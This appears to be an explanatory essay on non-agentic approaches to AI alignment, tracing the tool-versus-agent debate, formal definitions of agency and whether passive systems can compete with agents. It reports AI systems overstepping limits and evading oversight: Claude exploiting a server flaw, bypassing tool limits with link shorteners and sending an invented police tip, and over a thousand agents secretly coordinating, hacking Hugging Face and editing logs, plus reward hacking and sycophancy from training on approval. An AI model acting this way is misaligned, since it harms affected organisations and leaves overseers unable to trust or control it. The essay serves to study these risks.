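# Non-agentic approaches to AI alignment: interpretability tools, debate and iterated amplification

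## What aligning an AI without building an agent means

AI alignment is the effort to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend and pursue the goals people want. Much of the work concerns agents, which are systems that choose actions to bring about some state of the world, such as a program that books travel or repairs software on its own. In non-agentic approaches, people ask an AI for information, such as an answer, a probability, an argument or a look at what it has learned, and then decide for themselves what to do instead of handing the task to an agent. The main proposals are interpretability, debate, iterated amplification and a newer design, a predictor with no preference about the effects of its predictions.

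"Alignment" has several meanings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, defines it as creating or modifying AI "to meet intended behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align, as well as which properties it should have. The least demanding view counts a system as aligned if it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. A stricter view requires the system to try to do what its operator wants, though it may still fail through ignorance or misunderstanding. A system that does well at every task people set it while pursuing something else would be aligned on the first view but not on the second.

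### How a model gets its training signal

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units, and nobody writes out the rules that the finished network follows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the work in stages. In pre-training, developers expose the network to billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound, which gives it broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model for use. At either stage, the adjustments depend on a training signal, which measures how good the model's output was.

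The simplest signal is a set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect good responses, written by people or existing models, and adjust the model's weights until it produces similar ones.

Developers can also train a model using human ratings. The model writes its own responses, people rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them and use it for most of the rating.

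For some tasks, a program can supply the signal by running the model's code against tests or checking its answer to a math problem against a known solution. Developers mix all of these signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes combining reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and notes that the weight given to each signal shapes the model's behavior.

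Each of these signals needs someone or something that can recognise a good output. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by how much of this a person can manage. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. Other tasks, such as a backflip by a simulated robot, are too hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. For a third group, a person cannot tell whether the answer is right even after hearing it explained. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives as examples economic policy, research at the scientific frontier and the security of a large computer network. One could judge an economic policy by waiting several years to see whether the economy grew, but that signal is far too slow to train on.

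### When the supervisor cannot tell

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. One is to calculate a characteristic time in a four-dimensional model of a black string, a relative of the black hole. A published paper had solved a similar problem in five dimensions, and one of its authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Two of the systems, built on Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used formulas from that paper without adapting them to four dimensions and got the wrong answer. A specialist could spot the mistake, but most physicists could not have solved the problem themselves, and they would probably see a derivation that draws on the right paper, uses its equations and arrives at a definite number.

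Suppose that one of those physicists is the supervisor, the person whose judgment supplies the training signal. The supervisor approves the answer, and training then makes the model more likely to produce answers that look carefully derived. A correct answer would have received no more approval, and might have received less if it was longer or harder to follow. The supervision problem is that once people cannot tell whether an answer is right, training on their approval rewards answers that merely look right.

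Specialists have the problem too. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, but Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong. When they went back to the experts who had contributed the problems, they found that Astra's answers were correct and the experts' solutions contained subtle errors. Using the original solutions as a training signal would have penalised correct physics.

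That result was not unusual. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to re-examine questions from widely used physics tests. Of 152 apparent failures on three tests drawn from public sources, they attributed 148 to the question, the reference solution or the grading, and four to the model. They had chosen only questions on which every attempt by one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was marked wrong, so the proportion applies to apparent failures and not to the tests as a whole. Some of the faults were elementary. For example, one grading program gave no credit for the answer P/(3√6) because the reference solution had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

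An automatic check is only as good as its match with the question people care about. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) makes this point about proof assistants, programs that verify each step of a formal mathematical proof. If a proof assistant accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but the program doesn't check whether that statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind. And if acceptance is the only measure of success, a model that revises its work until the proof passes does equally well by replacing the mathematician's argument as by translating it.

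It is harder to say how much approval training misleads people in practice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after RLHF by giving people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a computer program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after.

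The set-up had serious faults, though. Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) that it cut the stories short. In roughly 86 to 88% of cases, too little of the story remained for the model to work out the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. Training under these conditions could teach the model to be persuasive but hardly to be right. When the critics reran one version with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute these numbers, which deserve little weight.

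A failed product provides better evidence that the mechanism operates outside the laboratory. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI attributed this in part to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had probably helped to weaken the main signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The update combined several changes, so the clicks may not be the only cause, and the fault was excessive agreeableness rather than errors in technical work. Still, users approved of responses that were bad for them, and training on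 that approval produced more of those responses.

In this kind of failure, which researchers call reward hacking, a system scores well by exploiting errors in the reward instead of doing the intended task. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes this as satisfying the letter of an objective while perverting its spirit. Reward hacking is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

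The terms outer alignment and inner alignment distinguish two ways training can go wrong. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) defines outer alignment as whether people would like a model that really did try to achieve its training objective. Approval by an outmatched physicist fails this test, because the model that best achieves it is the most convincing one. Inner alignment is whether the trained model pursues that objective or some other goal that happened to produce good scores during training, which can happen even if the objective is flawless.

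Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor evaluate a stronger system's work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the phrase to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to make good use of limited human attention. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that might outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The main worry had shifted from supervisors' lack of time to their lack of ability. The 2026 paper finds progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

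### Four proposals and a disputed label

Interpretability researchers study what a neural network computes by examining its weights and internal activity. People can use interpretability to check a model for signs of deception. Under a proposal called microscope AI, they would use it to extract knowledge from a predictive model without ever using that model to act.

In debate, two models argue for competing answers in front of a judge, and training rewards the model the judge picks. Proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that a judge who could not have found a flaw alone can recognise it once an opponent points it out.

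In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to several copies of the current model. Developers then train the model to reproduce the combined answer, and repeat the process with the improved model.

A disinterested predictor is a system trained only to assign accurate probabilities to statements, with no reward for the effects its predictions have. The best-known version is "Scientist AI", which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. It could, for example, estimate how likely an agent's next action is to break a safety rule.

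The systems in these proposals all produce information for people to use rather than act on their behalf. This distinction is not always clear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* envisages non-agentic systems that would block an agent's unsafe actions. If software does the blocking automatically, without anyone looking at the predictor's estimate, the estimate becomes part of a decision, even though the predictor itself still only produces a number.

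A deeper objection is that some of these methods may not be non-agentic at all, and the papers that introduced them support this. Irving and colleagues call their debating models "agents" throughout, but that proves little on its own, since in machine learning the word often means little more than "the model in training". The design of debate is stronger evidence. Irving and colleagues deliberately put no restriction on the structure of the models, because they wanted a safe method that could compete with unsafe ones. They also meant debate to cover actions. To train a system that operates a robot, the models would hold one debate per action, and after training the system could choose its actions without debates.

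Amplification has a similar history. Christiano and colleagues introduced it as a way for a human expert to train "an ML agent X". They chose question-answering as the task for their paper, but they could have chosen others. They suspected that in many important applications, developers would derive a reward from the amplified system and train the model to maximise it, which is how developers commonly train agents. The Singapore Consensus lists debate under scalable oversight and gives non-agentic systems a separate entry, with Scientist AI as the example.

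For debate and amplification, "non-agentic" can only describe how people train and use a system. A model that only answers questions might still develop goals, and neither method rules this out. Interpretability differs from both because its tools work on agents as well as on passive models.

It therefore makes sense to ask the same two questions of each approach and give less weight to its label. First, what must be true of the AI system, and of the people or models supervising it, before anyone can rely on the information it provides? Second, how feasible is the approach? Developers would have to be able to afford to train the system and find it useful enough to choose over an agent.

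## How a tool, an oracle and an agent differ

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute assumed any powerful AI would be an agent. He thought it could just as well be a tool, such as Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and ask again. Google Maps plans routes far better than Karnofsky does, but it has no desires and therefore no reason to trick anyone.

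He wrote that a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's probable results and other actions that would score well, while an agent carries the action out. The same software can often do either. IBM's Watson acted as an agent when it spoke its answers on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but it could also have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each.

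Karnofsky had already sketched a tool with general intelligence as a short program, in an email exchange with the programmer Jaan Tallinn, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). It has four steps:

1. Turn the user's request into a function U that scores outcomes.
2. For each action a on a fixed list, predict the outcome f(a, D) from a fixed set of data D.
3. Keep the action with the highest score, U(f(a, D)).
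4. Report that action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and conditions.

The program is an agent if its last step executes the action instead of reporting it. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function f would have to do anything that people and computers of the time could not.

He also distinguished his tool from an oracle, a system that only answers questions. In the institute's discussions that he had seen, an oracle was a hostile AI with its own goals, kept in a box and forced to answer. In his exchange with Tallinn, it was an AI designed with the goal of answering helpfully, which he expected to be about as hard to design as a safe agent. A tool has no goals, so he saw no need to confine it or make it benevolent. It might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but there would be no reason to expect deliberate deception.

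The line between tools and oracles is less clear than this suggests, since Karnofsky had called his own design a form of oracle in 2011. If "oracle" means any system that only answers questions, whether or not it has goals, then his tool is an oracle without goals. Whether an oracle has goals matters because isolation is weak protection. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) cites a 2012 argument by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom that isolating an oracle guarantees little if its goals conflict with those of its users.

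### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, answered Karnofsky later in 2012. He accepted that a system that only proposes plans might be the best design, but denied that it would avoid the hard problems of building a safe agent.

He first argues that a real planner has to search selectively. Karnofsky's program checks every possible action, but even Google Maps does not check every possible route, and no computer could check every possible way to cure cancer. The plan a real planner finds therefore depends on which plans its search method reaches easily, as well as on the user's scoring function.

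Yudkowsky also argued that searching well across open domains takes original reasoning. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce an algorithm that solves any position in 20 or fewer. They had to do new mathematics and write new programs because the brain's ordinary ability to plan was not enough. A planner that improved on their work would have to do the same. Such a planner would be much less like Google Maps than the comparison implies.

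People might also be unable to check its plans. The full explanation of why a chess computer recommends a pawn move is a tree of billions of continuations. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may have no way to confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. They would have to trust the answer, like the outmatched physicist who supervises a model in the previous section.

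If the program must give explanations that people understand, it has to predict how each one would affect the reader and choose between them on that basis. It is then optimising something about a person, even though it only displays text. Suppose it scores explanations by whether the reader ends up with accurate beliefs about what will happen. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The program replies that the patient will certainly die soon, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast correct and eliminates the disease at no cost. Scoring explanations by the reader's happiness would bring other problems, such as pressure to persuade people to take drugs. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain.

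Karnofsky had answered some objections in advance. A tool that needs more data can recommend collecting it, and people can decide whether to do so. It can help improve its own code in a process that stops after a set number of rounds. After Yudkowsky's reply, he added that programmers often build usable displays for software that does not "think" as its users do. Yudkowsky thought the comparison with existing software was misleading, because Google Maps is much simpler than a general intelligence. The winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107 algorithms, and its output would already be much harder to explain than that of Google Maps.

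Karnofsky's argument is stronger for the program as he described it. The function U scores what would happen if someone took the action, and nothing scores the report, so a misleading report would not raise the score. Yudkowsky's objection applies once developers score the report itself, as chatbot developers now routinely do when they train models on human ratings. Karnofsky also assumed that programmers can separate the calculation from the action, though he was "not highly confident" that intelligence always divides this way. Developers don't write out the steps a neural network follows, so they can withhold the means to act but cannot confirm by reading the code that the network has no goals.

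Tallinn had raised a simpler problem in 2011. Even if the predictor is harmless, anyone can write a short "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best action and then performs that action. His example was a program that keeps querying the predictor for which data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would "probably though not definitely" produce an agent, but he worried more about a person using the tool to seize power. He expected people to connect software to the world only when they were very confident it was safe. That expectation has not held up well. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent gave hundreds of others the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and they adopted it.

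### Three components of agency

LawZero, the organisation developing Scientist AI, treats agency as a matter of degree. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence.

Affordances are the actions available to a system. A weighing scale can only display a number, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to the preferred ones. For example, a classifier that learns to assign accurate probabilities to "cat" and "dog" has no preference between them, but it gains one if its developers give cats twice the weight. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it.

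A system is agentic to the extent that it has intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. LawZero wants to limit the last two without limiting intelligence. A system that cannot act cannot change the world, however much it knows, and one with no preferences has no reason to push the world in any particular direction. Fornasiere and colleagues compare their ideal to the laws of physics, which predict an apple's fall in the same way whoever is sleeping under the tree. Developers could instead restrict intelligence by building a system that knows only one field, but it would be much less useful for answering difficult questions.

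In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) limit two components of agency rather than one, because agency comes in degrees and either restriction could be incomplete. They point out that even an AI confined to an isolated computer can affect the world through the people who operate it. Their design therefore outputs only probabilities, and each question has a single correct probability given the system's model of the world. A perfectly trained system could not choose an answer because of its effects. A real network only approximates this, and some forecasts, such as a prediction about an election, can change the event they describe. LawZero's training method is meant to keep a forecast's effects from influencing what the system learns.

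Intelligence may require goals. In an earlier essay that Karnofsky quotes, Yudkowsky argued that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose what to learn and which lines of reasoning to follow. LawZero responds by letting one component explore ideas freely while a separate, neutral one estimates whether they are true. Yudkowsky's argument still partly applies, because some part of the system has to direct the search.

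### Two formal definitions

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that fits a pipe and blocks the water is not an agent, because it would not change shape if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. The experimenter then lowers the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to the left passes the test.

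The experimenter can also check whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. To do this, the experimenter makes the choice irrelevant to where the mouse ends up, and lets the mouse learn this too. If the mouse is an agent, it should then stop responding to the position of the cheese.

This test gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures how well a proposed goal predicts what a system does. Its example is a simpler mouse, which can see the cheese and doesn't slip. Getting the cheese is worth U = 1 and missing it is worth U = −1. The paper models the mouse as choosing each direction with probability proportional to exp(βU), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If the mouse heads for the cheese 80% of the time, the best fit is β = ln 2, since 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8.

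The score is the average log-probability that this model assigns to the mouse's choices, minus the log-probability they would have if a coin toss decided them. Here it is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. The score is also 0 for any goal that the system's choices cannot affect.

### Five hard cases

The table applies these accounts to five systems. The original works discuss only some of them, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

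| System | Does it carry out actions? | LawZero's three components | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Does a goal predict its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | No | Few affordances, narrow intelligence | Not for the sake of the effects | Yes, if drivers follow it |
| Chess engine | Only if it makes the moves | Clear goal, but limited to chess | Depends on how it works | Yes |
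| Self-driving car | Yes | Clear goal, but limited to driving | Not if its policy is fixed | Yes |
| Language model voicing a character | No, it writes text | Broad knowledge, imitated goals | Perhaps, within a conversation | Yes, for the character's goal |
| Predictor in a loop | Yes | All three | Yes | Yes |

A route planner is Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, but it may still have a goal in LawZero's sense. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, and a planner that ranks fast routes above slow ones seems to have a similar preference. Karnofsky would answer that one can fit a utility function to any behaviour without showing that the function drives the program. The check by Kenton and colleagues supports him. An ordinary planner has no information about whether anyone follows its advice, so it would keep responding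 to traffic even if its routes had no effect.

Whether a chess engine counts as an agent can depend on how it chooses moves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) looks only at behaviour, so an engine shows agency if it reliably moves toward checkmate whatever strategy its opponent uses, and there is no need to assume that it "wants" to win. But one engine may search through future positions while another uses a trained network that proposes a move at once. If the rules changed so that the player who gets checkmated wins, the searching engine would look for ways to be mated once somebody entered the new rules, whereas the network would play as before until somebody retrained it. Only the searching engine adapts in the way Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. MacDermott and colleagues would give both engines the same score for the goal of winning if they had made identical moves under the old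 rules.

A self-driving car, which plans a route and follows it, fits the definition of an agent in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) because it continually observes its surroundings, acts and adjusts to the results. But if its driving policy were fixed and its steering worked in reverse, it might drive off the road. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat, which would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. They would say that the thermostat and its designers together form an agent, because the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. The car's agency would likewise come largely from the people and the training process that produced it. Bengio and colleagues describe autonomous driving as a narrow form of agency, which reduces the risks without removing them.

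Fornasiere and colleagues consider a language model that has only learned to predict human text to have no goals as a predictor. It can still behave like an agent when it produces text, because the people it imitates are agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) does not count a language model without memory as an agent, because it does not pursue goals from one interaction to the next. But if a user asks such a model to play a salesperson determined to close a deal, the character may pursue the sale skilfully throughout the conversation, and change its pitch on learning that the customer cares about price. MacDermott and colleagues' measure could therefore give the model's replies a high score for the goal of closing the deal.

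It is harder to tell whether the goal belongs to the model or only to the character. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) discusses the objection that a language model's answers vary too much between users and prompts to reflect stable beliefs. Checking for stability would work for goals too. If the model tries to sell things whatever role users give it, the goal probably belongs to the model.

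The predictor in a loop is Tallinn's case. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could build one from Scientist AI by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answer with ordinary code, and feeding back what happens. Each call to the unchanged predictor produces only a probability, but the loop as a whole acts, pursues a goal and adjusts to the results, so it is an agent on every account in the table. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) accept this and put any agency their system needs into the surrounding code, where people can inspect it and the predictor can check proposed actions for harm.

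A loop can also run inside an oracle. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) counts an oracle as agentic if it breaks a goal into parts, asks itself intermediate questions, revises its plan and decides when to stop, even if it has no access to anything outside itself. Users send it a question and receive an answer, as they would with a simple predictor, so they cannot tell from the format which kind of system they are using.

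## Whether passive systems can compete with agents

A short program can turn a predictor into an agent, so anyone who builds a good predictor has to decide whether to have a person choose how to act on its answers. Involving a person costs money and slows the work down. Supporters think this is worthwhile because a system that pursues goals has reasons to gather resources and avoid correction, whatever the goals are. Critics answer that agents will be so much more useful that hardly anyone will accept the extra expense and delay.

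### The case for restraint

An agent analysing a large set of medical records cannot finish if the operator switches it off halfway, and it will finish sooner with more computers. Staying in operation and controlling resources would help with almost any other task too. Researchers call such intermediate aims instrumental goals.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio attributes these behaviours to how developers train models, and he presents his whole argument as a set of hypotheses. Pre-training teaches a model to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals, and self-preservation is a common theme in that text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for correct answers, for completing tasks with software tools and for behaviour that raters approve of. The rewards stop when training ends, but the model continues to behave as if it were still receiving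 them. Bengio therefore treats the model as an approximate search for the actions most likely to achieve its goals. Larger models with longer training search better, so he expects misbehaviour could become more severe unless developers change how they train models.

The incidents of 2026 are stronger evidence that agents push past obstacles than that they try to survive. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its model Claude did on real websites and systems, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Most of the tasks were mundane, such as searching the web or filling in forms.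 In most cases Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which the company calls persistence. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude also sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It thinks clearer instructions might have prevented some of the failures, but people give agents unclear instructions every day.

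Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four more serious cases, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access. The false instructions do not fully explain what happened, because Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that this was no simulation, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. However, the models kept to their assigned exercises, worked alone and concealed nothing, and in some cases they tried to stop.

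In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents coordinated with each other and tried to hide what they had done. Santos Paulo (2026) reports in *‘Oh my god!’: 1,206 AIs built their own secret chatroom* that 1,206 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a shared message board during a test of their hacking skills. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages in a week and planned how to cheat. About 700 of them broke into Hugging Face to look for information, and agents then tried to edit their activity logs. Bengio's account predicts this kind of cooperation when agents' goals overlap. But the agents were still trying to do well on the test, so the incident is better evidence of cheating and concealment than of a drive to survive.

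### Why tools might lose

Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, accepts that agents can do harm but argues that confining AI to answering questions is no solution. He expects people who use agents to outcompete people who use tools, because agents act faster and become more intelligent.

The argument about speed rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a person accounts for a share h of the time a job takes, even infinitely fast software can speed up the whole job by a factor of at most 1/h. If a trading firm's human overseer causes half the delay, faster software can at most double the firm's speed. The pressure to remove the person also grows as the software improves. Suppose the software needs nine minutes and a person needs one minute to check the result. Removing the person saves only a tenth of the time. Once the software is ten times as fast, the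 job takes 1.9 minutes, and removing the person would save more than half of that.

As computing gets cheaper, human checking makes up a larger share of the cost of a job. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, if a job now needs $90 of computing and $10 of human checking, the computing will cost about $1.40 in three years, and the checking, still $10, will make up almost nine tenths of the bill. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect tasks that still require people to become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them.

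The disadvantage of passive systems depends on the job, and it is much smaller in drug discovery than in trading. One of Gwern's own examples of a tool is a system that predicts which chemical compounds will make useful drugs, after which doctors run the trials. Trials take years, so a chemist who spends a week studying the predictions adds very little delay.

Gwern adds that people eventually become a source of error. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves, and later players mainly picked from the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. But a chess program's aim is never in doubt, whereas a person who oversees an agent may be there to judge whether it should be doing the task at all. An agent's skill at the task does not settle that question.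 Gwern also mentions the trading firm Knight Capital as a warning that, with few people involved, it can be hard to understand a fault and intervene before the losses mount.

The argument that agents will be more intelligent is that a system learns better if it can choose its own data and computations. Suppose a model has to find the temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, at which a material fails. If the test temperatures are random, it needs on the order of 1,000 tests to locate the answer to within a degree. If it chooses each temperature to halve the remaining range, it needs only ten, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In problems like this one, the number of samples needed to reach an error of ε is proportional to 1/ε if they are random, but only to log(1/ε) if the system chooses them.

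DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from a collection of human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It then played against itself, explored positions that appeared in none of those games, and became superhuman. Gwern also argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. Gwern acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

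Much of this evidence relies on a very broad sense of "action". Gwern includes attention, which lets a network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, and the choice of how long to compute. But neither a network with attention nor the program that chooses temperatures needs to prefer one state of the world to another. The examples show that a system does better when it controls its own learning, but they don't establish whether it also needs goals in the outside world. AlphaGo did learn by trying to win, but only inside a game. Passive systems are at a clearer disadvantage with physical skills. A collection of random robot-arm movements would contain almost no successful grips, so a system that cannot try things out would have very little to learn from.

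Gwern's remaining premise is that buyers want results. A driver, for example, wants to reach the destination and accepts directions only as a substitute. Regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, but Gwern expects the pressure to adopt them to persist and agents to win unless they are considerably worse than passive systems.

### When the best plan uses the planner

Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool might recommend being turned into an agent. He imagines a tool that has to find the best plan for some goal using only the resources of the person in charge, such as money, energy and influence. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be cleverer than anything else the person has. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the cleverer the tool is, the better this plan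 becomes. The plan might do this indirectly. It could involve copying the tool's software into another machine, or getting people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it recommends.

One reader objected that a tool told to do something bounded, such as make a million paperclips and stop, would not create an agent that never stops. Armstrong replied that an instruction to suggest a plan and stop limits only the tool, and the plan can still describe an agent. Another objection was that nobody had specified these tools well enough to predict how they would fail. Armstrong conceded that he could demonstrate the result only in a toy case, and that the real question was how far it generalised.

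Armstrong's title claims more than his argument shows. A planner can rank "run me as an agent" first without wanting anything, just as a route planner can recommend a toll road. Armstrong suggests a tool might also hide this part of its plan, but says this depends on the preferences its programmers gave it. Nothing in Karnofsky's program would lead it to hide this. The person in charge could read the plan and refuse, but the plan would often be good, and people under competitive pressure might well accept it.

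### Static prediction and bounded services

In his reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak does not dispute that agents are useful or that companies will build them, but he sees passive systems and agents as specialising rather than competing. He thinks it is hard to find a better way to turn computing power into intelligence than training a very large model to predict a fixed body data. Reinforcement learning can then turn that model into an agent, but in his view most of the agent's intelligence comes from the original training. He says that 99.9% of the computation for GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT, went into the predictor, and that a light addition made it a useful chatbot.

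That figure describes an old model, and developers have since come to rely on several kinds of reinforcement learning, as Bengio describes. Fixed data may also run short. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers could address a shortage by training on data that AI systems generate by acting in simulations and in the real world. A predictor can learn from such data without acting itself, but some agent has to produce it first. Barak's view is therefore stronger as a claim about where a model's broad knowledge comes from than as a claim that agents add little.

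Eric Drexler, in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, each with a bounded task, rather than a single agent with open-ended goals. A company might use one service to design a part, another to test the design and a third to estimate its cost. Developing new services could itself be a service, so the whole collection could become very capable without any component pursuing a long-term goal. Gwern summarises the report as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically despite the benefits of agency. But in a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler wrote that the importance of concerns about the danger from agents is "assumed, not debated".

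### What happened

Karnofsky wrote in 2012 that a tool should be the "default picture" of how general AI would work, and for a time he looked right. Large language models trained to predict text could write, translate, program and answer questions on almost any subject without acting in the world, which few people had expected. Drexler's picture was less accurate in one respect, because a single general model now does work that he would have divided among many narrow services.

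These models also understood instructions better than some researchers had feared. In 2017 Nate Soares, a researcher at the former Singularity Institute, used the example of a robot told to fill a cauldron to explain how hard it is to give a powerful system a common-sense goal. A participant in *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* (2023) answered that a robot running a language model would probably just fill the cauldron, without flooding the room. Another attributed this to training on human language. In the 2026 incidents, however, Claude worked around access limits without taking its instructions too literally. It apparently understood the task well enough but kept going where a sensible person would have stopped.

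Language models did not remain mere tools for long. Within weeks of getting access to GPT-3 in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run on its own. By 2023, a participant in the same discussion thought that Karnofsky deserved credit for anticipating the boom in text-generating models, but that Gwern was winning because developers were turning those models into agents as fast as they could. By late 2026, agents are a mass product and the main way to give a model a long task. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI-run conversion of a 500,000-line program between programming languages in under two weeks. At that rate of more than 35,000 lines a day, a person working eight hours a day would have to read more than one line every second to check them all.

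### Passive systems alongside agents

Gwern has therefore been largely right that companies would build agents and people would use them. Passive systems could still be useful for safety, because a passive system can check an agent instead of replacing it, as Bengio proposed in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025).

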